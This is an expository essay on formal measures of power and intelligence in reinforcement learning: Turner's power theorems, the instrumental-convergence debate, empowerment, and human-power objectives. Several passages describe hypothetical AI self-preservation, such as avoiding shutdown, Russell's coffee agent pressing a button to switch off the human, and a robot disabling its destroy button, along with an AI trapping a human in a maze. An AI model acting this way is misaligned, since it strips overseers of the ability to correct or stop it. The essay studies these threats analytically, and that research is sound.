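# Formal power as average achievable value across reward functions

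## Goals, rewards and power as an ability

Formal power measures how much an agent could achieve from a given situation across many possible goals. It is the average of the best results the agent could get from that situation under each goal. Alexander Turner, then a graduate student at Oregon State University, introduced the measure in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (2019). He wanted to study whether capable AI systems would gather resources and resist being switched off, even if nobody had given them either goal.

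The mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. The field's standard model of a situation is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, the actions available in each state, and a rule for which state comes next. In the video game Pac-Man, the state would be the whole screen. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action.

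### A robot that can switch itself off

Consider a cleaning robot in a world of five states. From its dock it can power down or go into the hall, and from the hall it can enter the kitchen or the office. It can't leave the kitchen, the office or the off state. A state that can't be left is called a terminal state, and shutdown is usually represented as one. The layout is copied from an example in Turner's essay *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, but the off state replaces a piece of candy.

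A policy assigns an action to every state. Only the dock and the hall offer a choice, with two options each, so the robot has four policies. Under two of them, the robot powers down at the dock. These two differ only in the action they assign to the hall, which the robot never reaches, so the four policies produce three distinct futures.

A reward function assigns a number to each state, and in this theory it stands for a goal. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 per time step in the kitchen, 0.2 in the office, 0.6 when off, and 0 in the dock or hall. The discount rate, a factor between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. At a rate of 0.9, a reward one step ahead counts for 90% of its full amount, and a reward two steps ahead for 81%. The value of a policy at a state is the expected total discounted reward from that state onward. A robot that heads from the dock to the kitchen collects nothing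 for two steps and then 1 per step forever, for a discounted total of $0.9^2/(1-0.9) = 8.1$. Powering down yields 5.4, and going to the office yields 1.62. The optimal policy for this reward function therefore takes the robot to the kitchen, and the optimal value of the dock is 8.1.

| State | Next states | Reward per step | Optimal value at discount rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | off or hall | 0 | 8.1 |
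| Hall | kitchen or office | 0 | 9 |
| Kitchen | kitchen | 1 | 10 |
| Office | office | 0.2 | 2 |
| Off | off | 0.6 | 6 |

Whether shutting down is optimal depends on the agent's patience. The kitchen gives more reward than being off, but a step later. At a discount rate of 0.5, powering down is worth 0.6 and the kitchen only 0.5, so the optimal policy is to shut down at once. The two options tie at 0.6, and above that the kitchen is worth more. Turner calls agents with a discount rate near 1 "farsighted".

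It depends even more on the reward function, which can assign shutdown a high reward. If the off state has a reward of 1 and every other state has 0, the robot does best by shutting down immediately, for a value of 9. Turner said in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, that one can trivially construct goals for which dying immediately is optimal. So no theorem could show that every goal favours staying on, but one can ask what share of possible goals do. The robot can end up in three places, two of which are beyond the hall. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution and the discount rate is close to 1, shutting down is optimal only about a third of the time.

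### Power as a capacity

Averaging over goals measures power as an ability, a broader sense of the word than military or political power. Turner's essay takes this idea from what Sattarov, in the book *Power and Technology*, calls the dispositional view. On this view, power is a person's or other entity's capacity or potential to bring about outcomes that matter socially, politically or morally. Turner drops the restriction to those outcomes and speaks of the ability to achieve goals in general. Ordinary language gives some support for this usage. On AXRP, Turner pointed out that the French *pouvoir* is both the verb "to be able to" and the noun "power".

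When the philosophers call power "dispositional", they mean that an agent can have it without ever using it, much as a glass is fragile even while it sits safely on the shelf. This differs from the everyday sense of a person's disposition, which is what they tend to do. Not every capacity counts as power of this kind. *A Broad Definition of Agential Power* separates the power of agents from the power of water to dissolve sugar, and from the power of a person's body to displace water after an accidental fall into a pond.

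Money is the standard example. Someone with a million in the bank has power even while asleep and with no plans for the money, because it would help with nearly anything they might decide to do. Social standing works similarly. Losing a limb takes away some power, and death takes away more or less all of it. But as Turner points out in his essay, banknotes would be of little use to someone living alone near Alpha Centauri. Money gives people power only where others will accept it. The measure therefore has to depend on an agent's whole position in its environment, which is why formal power is a property of states.

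The definition leaves out power over others, which people often care about more. A textbook chapter on political theory, *Power*, distinguishes "power to" from "power over", and Turner's quantity is a form of "power to". An agent can gain it without anyone else losing any. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, gave the example of an inventor who builds a computer and sells copies, which lets both the inventor and the customers do more than before. Fear about AI is mostly fear of power over people, and the 2021 version of Turner's paper states that no formal account yet existed of when a power-seeking agent would disempower others.

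### The thesis and its sceptics

Turner set out to formalise the instrumental convergence thesis, whose standard statement is in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that attaining certain things raises an agent's chance of realising its goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations. Bostrom concludes that these things are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". His candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. A machine whose only goal was to compute digits of pi would compute more of them if it had more computers and survived longer, even though it valued neither computers nor survival for their own sake.

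This argument moves from what would be useful to an agent to what the agent is likely to do. Bostrom makes that move by using "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so that a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would serve its goal. The argument therefore assumes an agent that has a final goal and reasons about how to reach it. Bostrom also notes that an agent may not find it worthwhile to gather more resources if it has no easy way to do so or faces rivals of similar strength.

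Sceptics thought that expecting AI to seek power projected human nature onto machines. The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), complained that people read "a parochial alpha-male psychology" into the concept of intelligence, and argued that goals are extraneous to intelligence itself. In Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (September 2019), the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate any more than horns do. Humans have intelligence and that drive, they wrote, because of natural selection, which AI never went through. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, objected to describing AI in human terms. When the head of DeepMind says that the Go program AlphaGo has the "goal" of beating the best players, this may be shorthand, but it can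 colour how even experts think about the system. Mitchell also doubted that a purely rational intelligence, separable from the emotions and cultural biases that shape human objectives, is possible at all.

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the online argument that the article set off. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, responded with an MDP in which the agent gets reward only for fetching coffee. A human has some probability, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The optimal policy then includes pressing the button, even though the model contains no hatred or survival instinct. Zador asked who says that this solution is optimal. Russell replied that it is optimal in the MDP as defined, which is true if pressing the button brings no penalty or delay.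 If pressing it delayed the coffee by one step, at a discount rate of 0.9, the optimal policy would not press it when the human's total chance of interfering was below 10%. Zador's question was therefore a fair one about any real situation, but it doesn't undermine Russell's point that the behaviour requires no human-like emotion.

LeCun's reply was mostly about which reward functions people will write down and what moves an animal or machine to act, rather than what is optimal for a given reward function. On the first point, he held that only a fool would give a very capable machine an objective without safeguards, much as only a fool would build a car without brakes. On the second, he thought that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired ones, since otherwise orangutans would be domineering.

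Pinker returned to the subject in a 2020 conversation with Russell for the Future of Life Institute, and offered two counterexamples to the idea that any intelligent system must preserve itself. An iPhone does nothing to stop its owner dropping it into a toilet, and a bee dies when it stings in defence of the colony. These examples count against the claim that self-preservation follows by definition, but they are weaker against Bostrom's thesis, which covers a wide range of goals and situations rather than all of them. The bee's death serves the goal that Pinker ascribes to it, the survival of the colony, and the phone isn't working out how to achieve anything.

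Turner asked a narrower question than most participants in this dispute. Russell had shown that one reward function in one environment could make a drastic action optimal. Turner fixed the environment and varied the reward function, to find out what features of an environment make power-seeking optimal for most goals. The 2019 paper described the sceptics' positions as "contradicted by reasonable interpretations of our theorems". Turner, Logan Smith, Rohin Shah, Andrew Critch and Prasad Tadepalli reworked the theorems in a 2021 version, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. In the AXRP interview that year, Turner said the key question was "what does optimal behavior tend to look like?" and that the paper by itself should not much change anyone's estimate of real-world risk, since it deals with optimal policies and agents that can observe everything.

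The second of these readings seems right. The theorems answer one form of the charge of anthropomorphism, since the tendency they establish comes from the structure of the environment and doesn't depend on reward functions that favor power. They don't refute LeCun's argument about safeguards. The 2021 version concedes that designers don't pick objectives at random, but adds that objectives without bad incentives may be hard to specify.

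### Able, inclined, best served

Bostrom gives filing a tax return as a mundane example of a convergent instrumental goal. Filing averts trouble that would interfere with most other things people want, yet nobody would normally say that people have a "drive" to do it. An accountant whose own return is overdue, for example, is able to file it, since she files forty a month for clients. Filing would also serve her best, whatever she wants from the coming year, because a fine would leave her less money for it. But she isn't inclined to file, so she doesn't.

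Each of these facts about her can change without the others changing. If she moves to a country where nobody on her income has to file, filing no longer serves any purpose of hers, but her skill and her reluctance stay the same. If she has a fixed habit of doing paperwork on the first Sunday of the month, she may well file there too, for no benefit. If she had never trained as an accountant, filing correctly would still serve her best in her home country, though she might make mistakes.

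The claim that a policy is optimal is a claim of the "would serve her best" kind. It depends only on the reward function, the discount rate and the environment, not on how any actual agent works. Suppose the cleaning robot picks its moves by flipping a coin. Under the reward function in the table, it achieves an average value of 5.13 from the dock, compared with an optimal value of 8.1, and it shuts itself down half the time. If the reward function changes, the optimal policy may change completely, but the robot will still shut itself down half the time. So we can't predict what the robot will do from a theorem that most reward functions favour the hall over the off switch, even though the theorem is true of the robot's world.

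Optimal value also doesn't measure a particular system's ability. A value of 8.1 means that some policy would collect 8.1, but the system may be nowhere near finding that policy. In the 2021 version of their paper, Turner and his coauthors acknowledged that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, though they expected their main conclusions to carry over. On the AXRP podcast, Turner noted that an agent that can't conceive of a power-seeking plan won't carry one out.

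The step from "optimal" to "likely" would be justified for a system that selects its actions because they serve some goal it has, and that is good at working out which actions those are. The optimal action is then a reasonable forecast of what the system will do, and Bostrom's inference from an action's usefulness to the system's conduct roughly holds. Whether a trained AI system fits that description is a separate question, and knowing the reward function used in its training doesn't answer it. In 2023 Turner added a note to the top of the essay calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", on the grounds that it gives a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning.

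## Computing the power of a state

The cleaning robot's dock had an optimal value of 8.1 under one reward function. Computing the dock's formal power means repeating that calculation for every reward function the robot might have, averaging the results weighted by each function's probability, and then applying two corrections to the average.

### From one reward function to an average

Write $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ for the optimal value of state $s$ under reward function $R$ at discount rate $\gamma$. The average also needs a probability distribution over reward functions, $\mathcal{D}$. The standard example in the 2021 paper by Turner and colleagues draws the reward of each state independently and uniformly from the range 0 to 1. Rewards have to stay within some bounds, or the average might not exist. The average optimal value is

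$$\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)\right].$$

The calculation finds the best policy for each reward function, then averages the values these policies achieve from the state. It's as if the agent arrived in the state, learned its goal, and acted perfectly from then on. If it had to choose a policy before learning its goal, then under uniform rewards every policy would average 1/2 per step from every state, and all states would be equally good. So under uniform rewards, states differ only because the agent can fit its policy to its goal.

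This average has two faults as a measure of power. First, it includes the present state's reward, which the agent collects just for being there. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 in the dock and 0 everywhere else. The dock then has the highest optimal value in the building, but the robot can't stay in the dock or come back to it, so it will get no further reward. Subtracting the present state's reward, $R(s)$, brings the dock's value down to 0.

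The other fault is that the average grows without limit as the agent becomes more patient. A terminal state with an average reward of 1/2 has an average optimal value of 5 at a discount rate of 0.9 and 50 at 0.99, although the agent has no choices in either case. The discounted weights on all steps after the present one add up to $\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Multiplying by the inverse, $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, makes them add up to 1. With both corrections, the definition is

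$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

A state's power is a weighted average of the rewards an optimal agent would collect from the next step onward, in units of reward per step. It can't exceed the expected reward of the best state in the environment. A state has this maximum power if the agent can move from it to any state in one step and stay there.

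If every state's reward comes from the same distribution, neither correction changes how states rank at a given discount rate, because one subtracts the same amount from every state on average and the other multiplies every state's result by the same number. The corrections matter when one compares discount rates, lets the rate approach 1, or uses different reward distributions for different states.

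### Three states worked through

Turner and colleagues compare three states under uniform rewards. The first is terminal, so the agent has only one possible future and the state's power is the average of a single reward draw, 1/2.

In the second, on the right of the diagram, the agent can stay put or move to a neighbouring state and stay there. From the next step onward it can therefore always be in whichever of the two has the higher reward, so its power is the expected maximum of two draws. In general, $n$ random points on a line from 0 to 1 cut it into $n+1$ gaps, which by symmetry have the same average length, $1/(n+1)$. The highest point lies one gap below 1, so its expected position is $n/(n+1)$, which is 2/3 for two draws. (By calculus, all $n$ points fall below $x$ with probability $x^n$, and integrating $1-x^n$ from 0 to 1 gives the same formula.)

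The left state also has a neighbour, but the agent can't stay there and must come straight back. Call the left state's reward $a$ and the neighbour's $b$. On the next step the agent can have whichever is larger. On the step after that it is back in the left state whatever it chose, and gets $a$. The pattern then repeats, so the rewards alternate between $\max(a,b)$ and $a$, and their weighted average is

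$$\frac{\max(a,b) + \gamma a}{1+\gamma}, \quad\text{with expectation}\quad \frac{\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma}{1+\gamma}.$$

| State | Power | At γ = 0.5 | At γ = 0.9 | As γ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Left | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) | 0.611 | 0.588 | 0.583 |
| Right | 2/3 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The left state loses power as the agent becomes more patient, because patience puts more weight on the steps where the agent has no choice.

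The same arithmetic applies to the cleaning robot. The hall's power is 2/3, since the kitchen and the office are both one step away and the robot can stay in either. The kitchen, the office and the off state each have a power of 1/2. The dock's power is 0.73 at a discount rate of 0.9 and approaches 3/4, the expected maximum of three draws, as the rate approaches 1. An action seeks more power than another if the expected power of the state it leads to is at least as high, so going into the hall seeks more power than switching off.

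### What the user has to choose

These figures depend on the reward distribution as well as the environment, so a power figure means little without its distribution. Suppose the distribution puts all its weight on a reward function that gives 1 for being off and 0 otherwise. Then the off state has a power of 1, the highest possible, and the hall has 0 despite its two exits. The dock also has 1, because the robot can switch off from there in one step. Turner and colleagues make this point about their own terminal state, and it is why their theorems compare each distribution with its orbit, the versions of it that swap which states get which rewards.

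A state's power also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Suppose the model splits the office into two states, one with the lamp on and one with it off, and the robot picks one as it enters. Under uniform rewards, the hall's power rises from 2/3 to 3/4, though the building is the same.

Changing the discount rate can change which of two states has more power. For example, suppose a corridor leads only to a lobby, from which the robot can enter any of three rooms and stay there. On the next step the robot must be in the lobby, where the average reward is 1/2. On every later step it can be in the best of the three rooms, where the average reward is 3/4. The corridor's power is therefore $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\gamma) + \tfrac{3}{4}\gamma$, which is less than the hall's power when the discount rate is below 2/3 and greater when it is above 2/3.

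For a patient agent, two states that it can move between freely have almost the same power. Turner and colleagues prove that if the agent can move from either state to the other in one step with certainty, their powers differ by at most $(1-\gamma)$ times the range of possible rewards. This is because an agent in the worse state can move to the better one and continue from there, losing only one step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount rate of 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. Large differences in power at high discount rates must therefore come from moves that the agent can't undo, or can undo only slowly.

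### Power in grids and mazes

Formulas like these get unwieldy beyond a handful of states. Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, computed power numerically instead. He sampled reward functions with uniformly distributed rewards and solved each by value iteration, a standard algorithm that repeatedly updates its estimates of optimal value until they converge. His environments were gridworlds, maps of square cells in which the agent can stay where it is or move to an adjacent open cell. On a 3×3 grid, power was highest in the centre and lowest in the corners.

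Harris then used a small maze with 31 open cells. At a discount rate of 0.01, power was highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest in dead ends. This follows from the formula for expected maxima. An agent that cares only about the next step has two options in a dead end, three in a corridor and four at a three-way junction, which gives powers of about 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5. At a discount rate of 0.99, power instead peaked at a few cells near the middle of the whole maze. A larger grid with 220 cells gave similar results. Harris suggested that far-sighted agents might end up competing for the few central positions.

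I would be careful with that suggestion, a reader might say, but the arithmetic settles part of it.

Every move in the maze is reversible, and the most central cell is at most seven steps from any other. So at a discount rate of 0.99, every cell's power is at most 0.07 below the central cell's. Harris's heat maps scale the colours to the highest and lowest values in each picture, so they show which cells rank highest but not how much an agent would gain by moving there.

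In Harris's grids, where the agent can stay in any cell, power always rises as the agent's planning horizon lengthens. Harris also wrote that this is always true, but the left state in the three-state example shows that it is not.

In reply to a comment, Harris predicted that an agent devoted to a single goal would first accumulate power and then use it up, ending with none. The cleaning robot illustrates the decline. As it goes to the kitchen, its power drops from 0.73 in the dock to 0.67 in the hall and 0.5 in the kitchen. It doesn't reach zero because, under uniform rewards, even a terminal state has a power of 0.5.

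### Two agents in one maze

Harris and Simon Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, put two agents in the same maze, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI. For each of its reward functions, the human learns the best policy while the AI moves at random. Harris and Suo then freeze the human's policies and let the AI learn its best response to each. This represents an AI that learns so much faster than people that their behavior seems fixed by comparison. An agent's power is its average value under the resulting pairs of policies, with the usual two corrections. The human's value is no longer optimal, because it learned its policies while the AI moved at random.

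The two agents' reward functions were statistically independent, so their goals were neither aligned nor opposed. Harris and Suo computed each agent's power at every pair of positions and measured the correlation between the two. A negative correlation means that positions good for one agent tend to be bad for the other.

| Discount rate | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
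| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Banning the agents from sharing a cell had opposite effects on short-sighted and far-sighted agents. Short-sighted agents got in each other's way when they stood next to each other, and both lost power, so they had a shared interest in keeping apart. When the agents were far-sighted, with a discount rate of 0.99, the AI had the most power where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. This advantage appeared fairly abruptly, at discount rates somewhere above 0.9.

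Harris's summary of the project calls the results "direct experimental evidence for the instrumental convergence thesis". That seems to me to overstate what the computations tested, and the first column of the table shows why.

The correlations there are negative, even though the agents can walk through each other, because each agent's reward depends on both agents' positions. Whenever the AI moves, the value of every cell to the human changes. If each agent's reward had depended only on its own position, neither could have affected the other, and the correlation would have been exactly zero. The assumption has some basis, since many real goals depend on what others are doing, but it accounts for much of the conflict. The rule that the human never adapts probably adds to the conflict. Harris and Suo say their conclusions rest on anecdotal examples, and they list other reward distributions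 as a priority for future work.

### Empowerment

Empowerment is an older measure of an agent's options that needs no distribution over goals. In *Empowerment* (2013), Christoph Salge, Cornelius Glackin and Daniel Polani define it as the channel capacity, a quantity from communication theory, between an agent's actions and its later sensor readings. The actions are treated as the message sent and the readings as the signal received, so the capacity is the most information the agent could send, on average, using any probability distribution over its actions. Like formal power, empowerment measures what the agent could do, regardless of what it actually does.

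Taking the best mixture of actions keeps redundant actions from distorting the result. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect while the other has a different one. If the agent chose each action equally often, its actions would carry only about 0.05 nats of information. Its empowerment is 0.69 nats, or one bit, which is the correct value for a choice between two outcomes.

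When the outcomes of actions are not random, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in a fixed number of steps. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) gives the proof. The actions determine the final state, so the information they carry about it equals the uncertainty about that state, which is greatest when all the reachable states are equally likely. The agent can make them equally likely by choosing one action sequence that leads to each state and picking among those sequences with equal probability. Over two steps, the cleaning robot has $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits of empowerment in the dock, 1 bit in the hall and none in the kitchen.

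Turner and colleagues object that empowerment depends on an arbitrary choice of how many steps to look ahead, and that it can give misleading answers. Suppose an agent in a corridor can enter either of two rooms but must return to the corridor on the next step. Its empowerment is 1 bit for any odd number of steps, when it could be in either room, and 0 for any even number, when it must be back in the corridor, so the value never settles. The corridor's formal power follows the same formula as the left state's and settles at 7/12.

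Their other objection is that empowerment can fail to measure an agent's control over intermediate states. Suppose an agent passes through one of two intermediate states and ends in one of two final states. In one world, the intermediate state it chooses determines the final state. In another, it can reach either final state from either intermediate one. Empowerment is 1 bit in both worlds at every horizon, but only in the second can the agent choose the better intermediate state and the better final state independently. With uniform rewards and a discount rate of 0.5, the agent's formal power is 0.617 in the first world and 0.667 in the second.

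These examples count against measuring empowerment by the final state alone. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that one could use whole trajectories instead, and *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) does so. In a deterministic world, its measure is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable trajectories, which gives 1 bit in the first world and 2 bits in the second. The user still has to choose how many steps to count.

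### Counting the goals a person can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, wanted a measure of human power that an AI system could be built to increase. Their measure counts goals, roughly speaking. A goal is a set of states that a person might want to bring about, and for each possible goal $g$ they estimate the probability $V(g)$ that the person would achieve it if they had it. The person's power, in bits, is

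$$W = \log_2 \sum_{g} V(g)^{\zeta}.$$

Someone who can achieve any one of $k$ goals with certainty has $\log_2 k$ bits of power, the same as their empowerment. The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1, which favours reliability. For example, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has a sum of 2 inside the logarithm, which gives 1 bit of power. If they can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different possible outcomes between them, the sum is $4 \times (1/2)^\zeta$. When $\zeta$ is 2, this sum is 1, which gives 0 bits.

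The main difference from Turner's definition is that people don't act optimally. In the model, they sometimes act from habit and otherwise choose better actions more often than worse ones, and a parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably they do so. They also plan for the worst action the machine hasn't ruled out, which gives the machine a reason to make binding commitments.

As a result, extra options can reduce a person's power. If each of $k$ options achieves a different goal, a person without habits picks the one they want with probability $e^\beta/(e^\beta + k - 1)$. With $\beta = 2$ and $\zeta = 2$, a person with two options succeeds 88% of the time and has 0.63 bits of power. With six options, they succeed 60% of the time and have 1.09 bits, and with a hundred, they succeed 7% of the time and have −1.05 bits. Power is highest at about $(e^\beta - 1)/(\zeta - 1)$ options, or six in this case.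 Empowerment would keep rising, to 6.64 bits at a hundred options.

Heitzig and Potham tested the measure in a gridworld where a locked door separated a person from part of the map. They trained a robot to increase the person's power without telling it where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This is a proof of concept with one person and a handful of cells. The measure can also favour less welcome behaviour. In a model with a pause button and a destroy button, the robot would usually leave the pause button working but disable the destroy button, because destroying the robot would permanently deprive the person of its help.

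*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives most of the formula from seven conditions. Four of them, including that relabelling the goals or adding an unreachable goal changes nothing, force the measure to be a function of a sum over goals. Preferring reliability makes each term in the sum convex. Requiring that a uniform delay never reverses a comparison makes each term a power function with an exponent above 1. The logarithm follows from requiring that power add up across two unrelated situations. The conditions don't determine how to score progress towards a single goal. For that, the paper uses a probability of success that shrinks with delay, which it calls a "pragmatic choice".

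Heitzig and Potham also leave the exponent open, but they favour 2 because it gives $\log_2 k$ bits to a person with full control over $k$ outcomes and $-\log_2 k$ to a person facing $k$ equally likely outcomes with no control. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they require every state, including the present one, to satisfy some possible goal. Power can't be negative under that condition, so this symmetry holds only in examples that violate it.

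The modeler must also choose the list of possible goals, and listing many variants of one goal inflates the count. Heitzig and Potham suggest avoiding this choice by making every state a possible goal. The count then depends on how the model divides the world into states, just as the hall's power did when the office became two states.

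## The power of a position and the intelligence of an agent

Formal power scores a position, so it does not depend on the competence of the agent in that position. At a discount rate of 0.9, the cleaning robot's dock has a formal power of 0.73 whether the robot in it plans perfectly or acts at random. The best-known formal definition of machine intelligence instead scores an agent, averaging over the situations that the agent might face. Both numbers average success across many goals, but a theorem about power does not automatically apply to anything intelligent.

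### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition that applied equally to flies, people, chatbots and learning algorithms. They collected dozens of informal definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) ranks this among the definitions closest to a consensus.

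In the formal version, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The agent has to learn its goal from the rewards, because a definition that covers every kind of machine can't assume that the machine understands instructions. Legg and Hutter took this idea from animal training, in which a dog learns from treats what its trainer wants. The goal is therefore part of the environment. A chess environment, for example, gives a reward for winning.

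Legg and Hutter cap the total reward in each environment at 1, so they don't need a discount rate. In one of their examples, the agent receives a reward of $2^{-k}$ on turn $k$ if its action differs from its previous one. An agent that alternates between two actions gets all the rewards, while one that acts at random gets about half.

The expected total reward is the value $V^\pi_\mu$ that agent $\pi$ attains in environment $\mu$. Universal intelligence adds up these values over the set $E$ of all environments that respect the limit on reward and that a computer could simulate, with a weight for each:

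$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu\in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^\pi_\mu.$$

Here $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity because a short loop can print it. The record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's gets about a thousandth of the weight.

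Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. When simple environments get most of the weight, an agent that learns by this principle does better on average, though it may still do badly in a particular case. In one of their examples, a questioner pays ten dollars every time the player says "yes", until the thirteenth round, when "yes" gets the player shot. A player who missed the pattern might say "no" and survive. Averaging over many environments keeps the effect of such luck small.

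IBM's chess computer Deep Blue has a very low universal intelligence, since it excels in one environment of small weight and fails almost everywhere else. A crude program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation would score higher, because it can exploit some regularities in most environments. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined, has the highest possible score. It weighs every computable environment by its simplicity and its fit with what the agent has seen so far, then takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Nobody can build AIXI or calculate an exact score for any agent, because no algorithm can compute $K$ in general.

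However, one can estimate scores by sampling. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, generated random programs in a very small programming language, ran each program as an environment, and averaged the rewards that an agent collected. They didn't need to apply the weights separately, because each extra bit of length already halves the chance of drawing a given program. One bit in each program determined whether to flip the sign of all its rewards, so an agent that acted at random would average zero.

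The score depends on the programming language, or "reference machine", used to measure complexity. Switching languages changes $K$ by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between them. Legg and Hutter expected this number to be small for reasonable languages. But the weights are powers of two, so a 20-bit difference can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

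Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much damage the choice of weights can do. They constructed weights that favour an environment in which any departure from some chosen policy leads to zero reward forever. An AIXI with these weights sticks to the policy, however poor it is, unless it expects almost no reward from continuing. They also proved that a suitable change of weights can bring AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum and any computable policy's score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Formal power has a similar weakness because it depends on the reward distribution. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, suggest that the freedom to choose weights could be useful. For instance, one could measure chess intelligence by choosing a language in which chess environments have short programs.

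### Putting the agent into formal power

Formal power assumes that you follow an optimal policy for every goal. Some policy would have you choose the winning ticket in the next lottery, so by this measure you have the power to win the jackpot. In an appendix to their 2021 paper, Turner and colleagues concede that this seems wrong, because people can't generally work out optimal policies.

Their remedy is to replace the optimal policy with a function called pol. It takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns a policy, which they describe informally as the best one the agent knows about. For discount rates between 0 and 1, the new definition amounts to

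$$\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^{\text{pol}(R,\gamma)}_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

The only change from formal power is that the value of the agent's own policy takes the place of the optimal value.

They illustrate the definition with a world that has $10^{10^{10}}$ actions. From the starting state, half of the actions lead left and half lead right. On the left, half of the actions lead to one terminal state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third terminal state, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. An agent that learns by trial and error will soon know how to reach three of the five terminal states, but it has practically no chance of finding the two rare actions on the right.

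With uniform rewards and a very patient agent, only the final state matters, and the formula for expected maxima gives the following powers.

| What the agent knows | Start | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| How to reach three terminal states | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| How to reach all five | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

In the starting state, power rises from 1/2 to 5/6 purely because the agent learns more. Its knowledge also affects which position is better for it. The right-hand state has more formal power because it leads to three outcomes, while the left-hand state leads to only two. But an agent that hasn't found the rare actions can reach just one outcome from the right, so it has more options if it goes left.

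Turner has proposed a similar quantity, the average return of an algorithm. The algorithm $A$ takes an environment without rewards, $M$, together with a reward function, and produces a policy. Its average return from state $s$ is

$$\int V_R^{A(M,R)}(s,\gamma)\,dF(R),$$

where $F$ describes the distribution of reward functions. In other words, one runs the algorithm on every reward function and averages the values of the policies it produces. This version leaves out formal power's two corrections. From the cleaning robot's dock, at a discount rate of 0.9 and with uniform rewards, an algorithm that always finds the optimal policy has an average return of about 7.1. One that ignores the reward function and flips coins has an average return of 5.

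### How nearly the definitions coincide

The average return of an algorithm connects formal power to universal intelligence. Each of Legg and Hutter's environments combines rules about what happens next with a source of reward, and universal intelligence averages over both. Averaging over rewards alone, with the rules and starting state fixed, gives a quantity that closely resembles the average return of an algorithm. If the algorithm always finds the optimal policy, this quantity is average optimal value, and formal power is that value with its two corrections.

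| Measure | What it averages over | What it holds fixed | What it scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal power | Reward functions | Environment, state, discount rate, optimal behaviour for each reward function | A position |
| Power under pol | Reward functions | Environment, state, discount rate, the agent's policy for each reward function | An agent in a position |
| Average return | Reward functions | Environment, state, discount rate, algorithm | An algorithm in a position |
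| Universal intelligence | Computable environments, including their rewards | The agent | An agent |

So the claim that the definitions nearly coincide has something to it, but it overlooks how the agent learns its goal. Formal power assumes that the agent knows its reward function from the outset. A Legg–Hutter agent has to act on the observations and rewards it has received so far. The highest score that a single policy can reach is therefore a maximum of averages, whereas formal power comes from an average of maxima, which is never smaller:

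$$\mathbb{E}_R\left[\max_\pi V^\pi_R\right] \;\geq\; \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_R\left[V^\pi_R\right].$$

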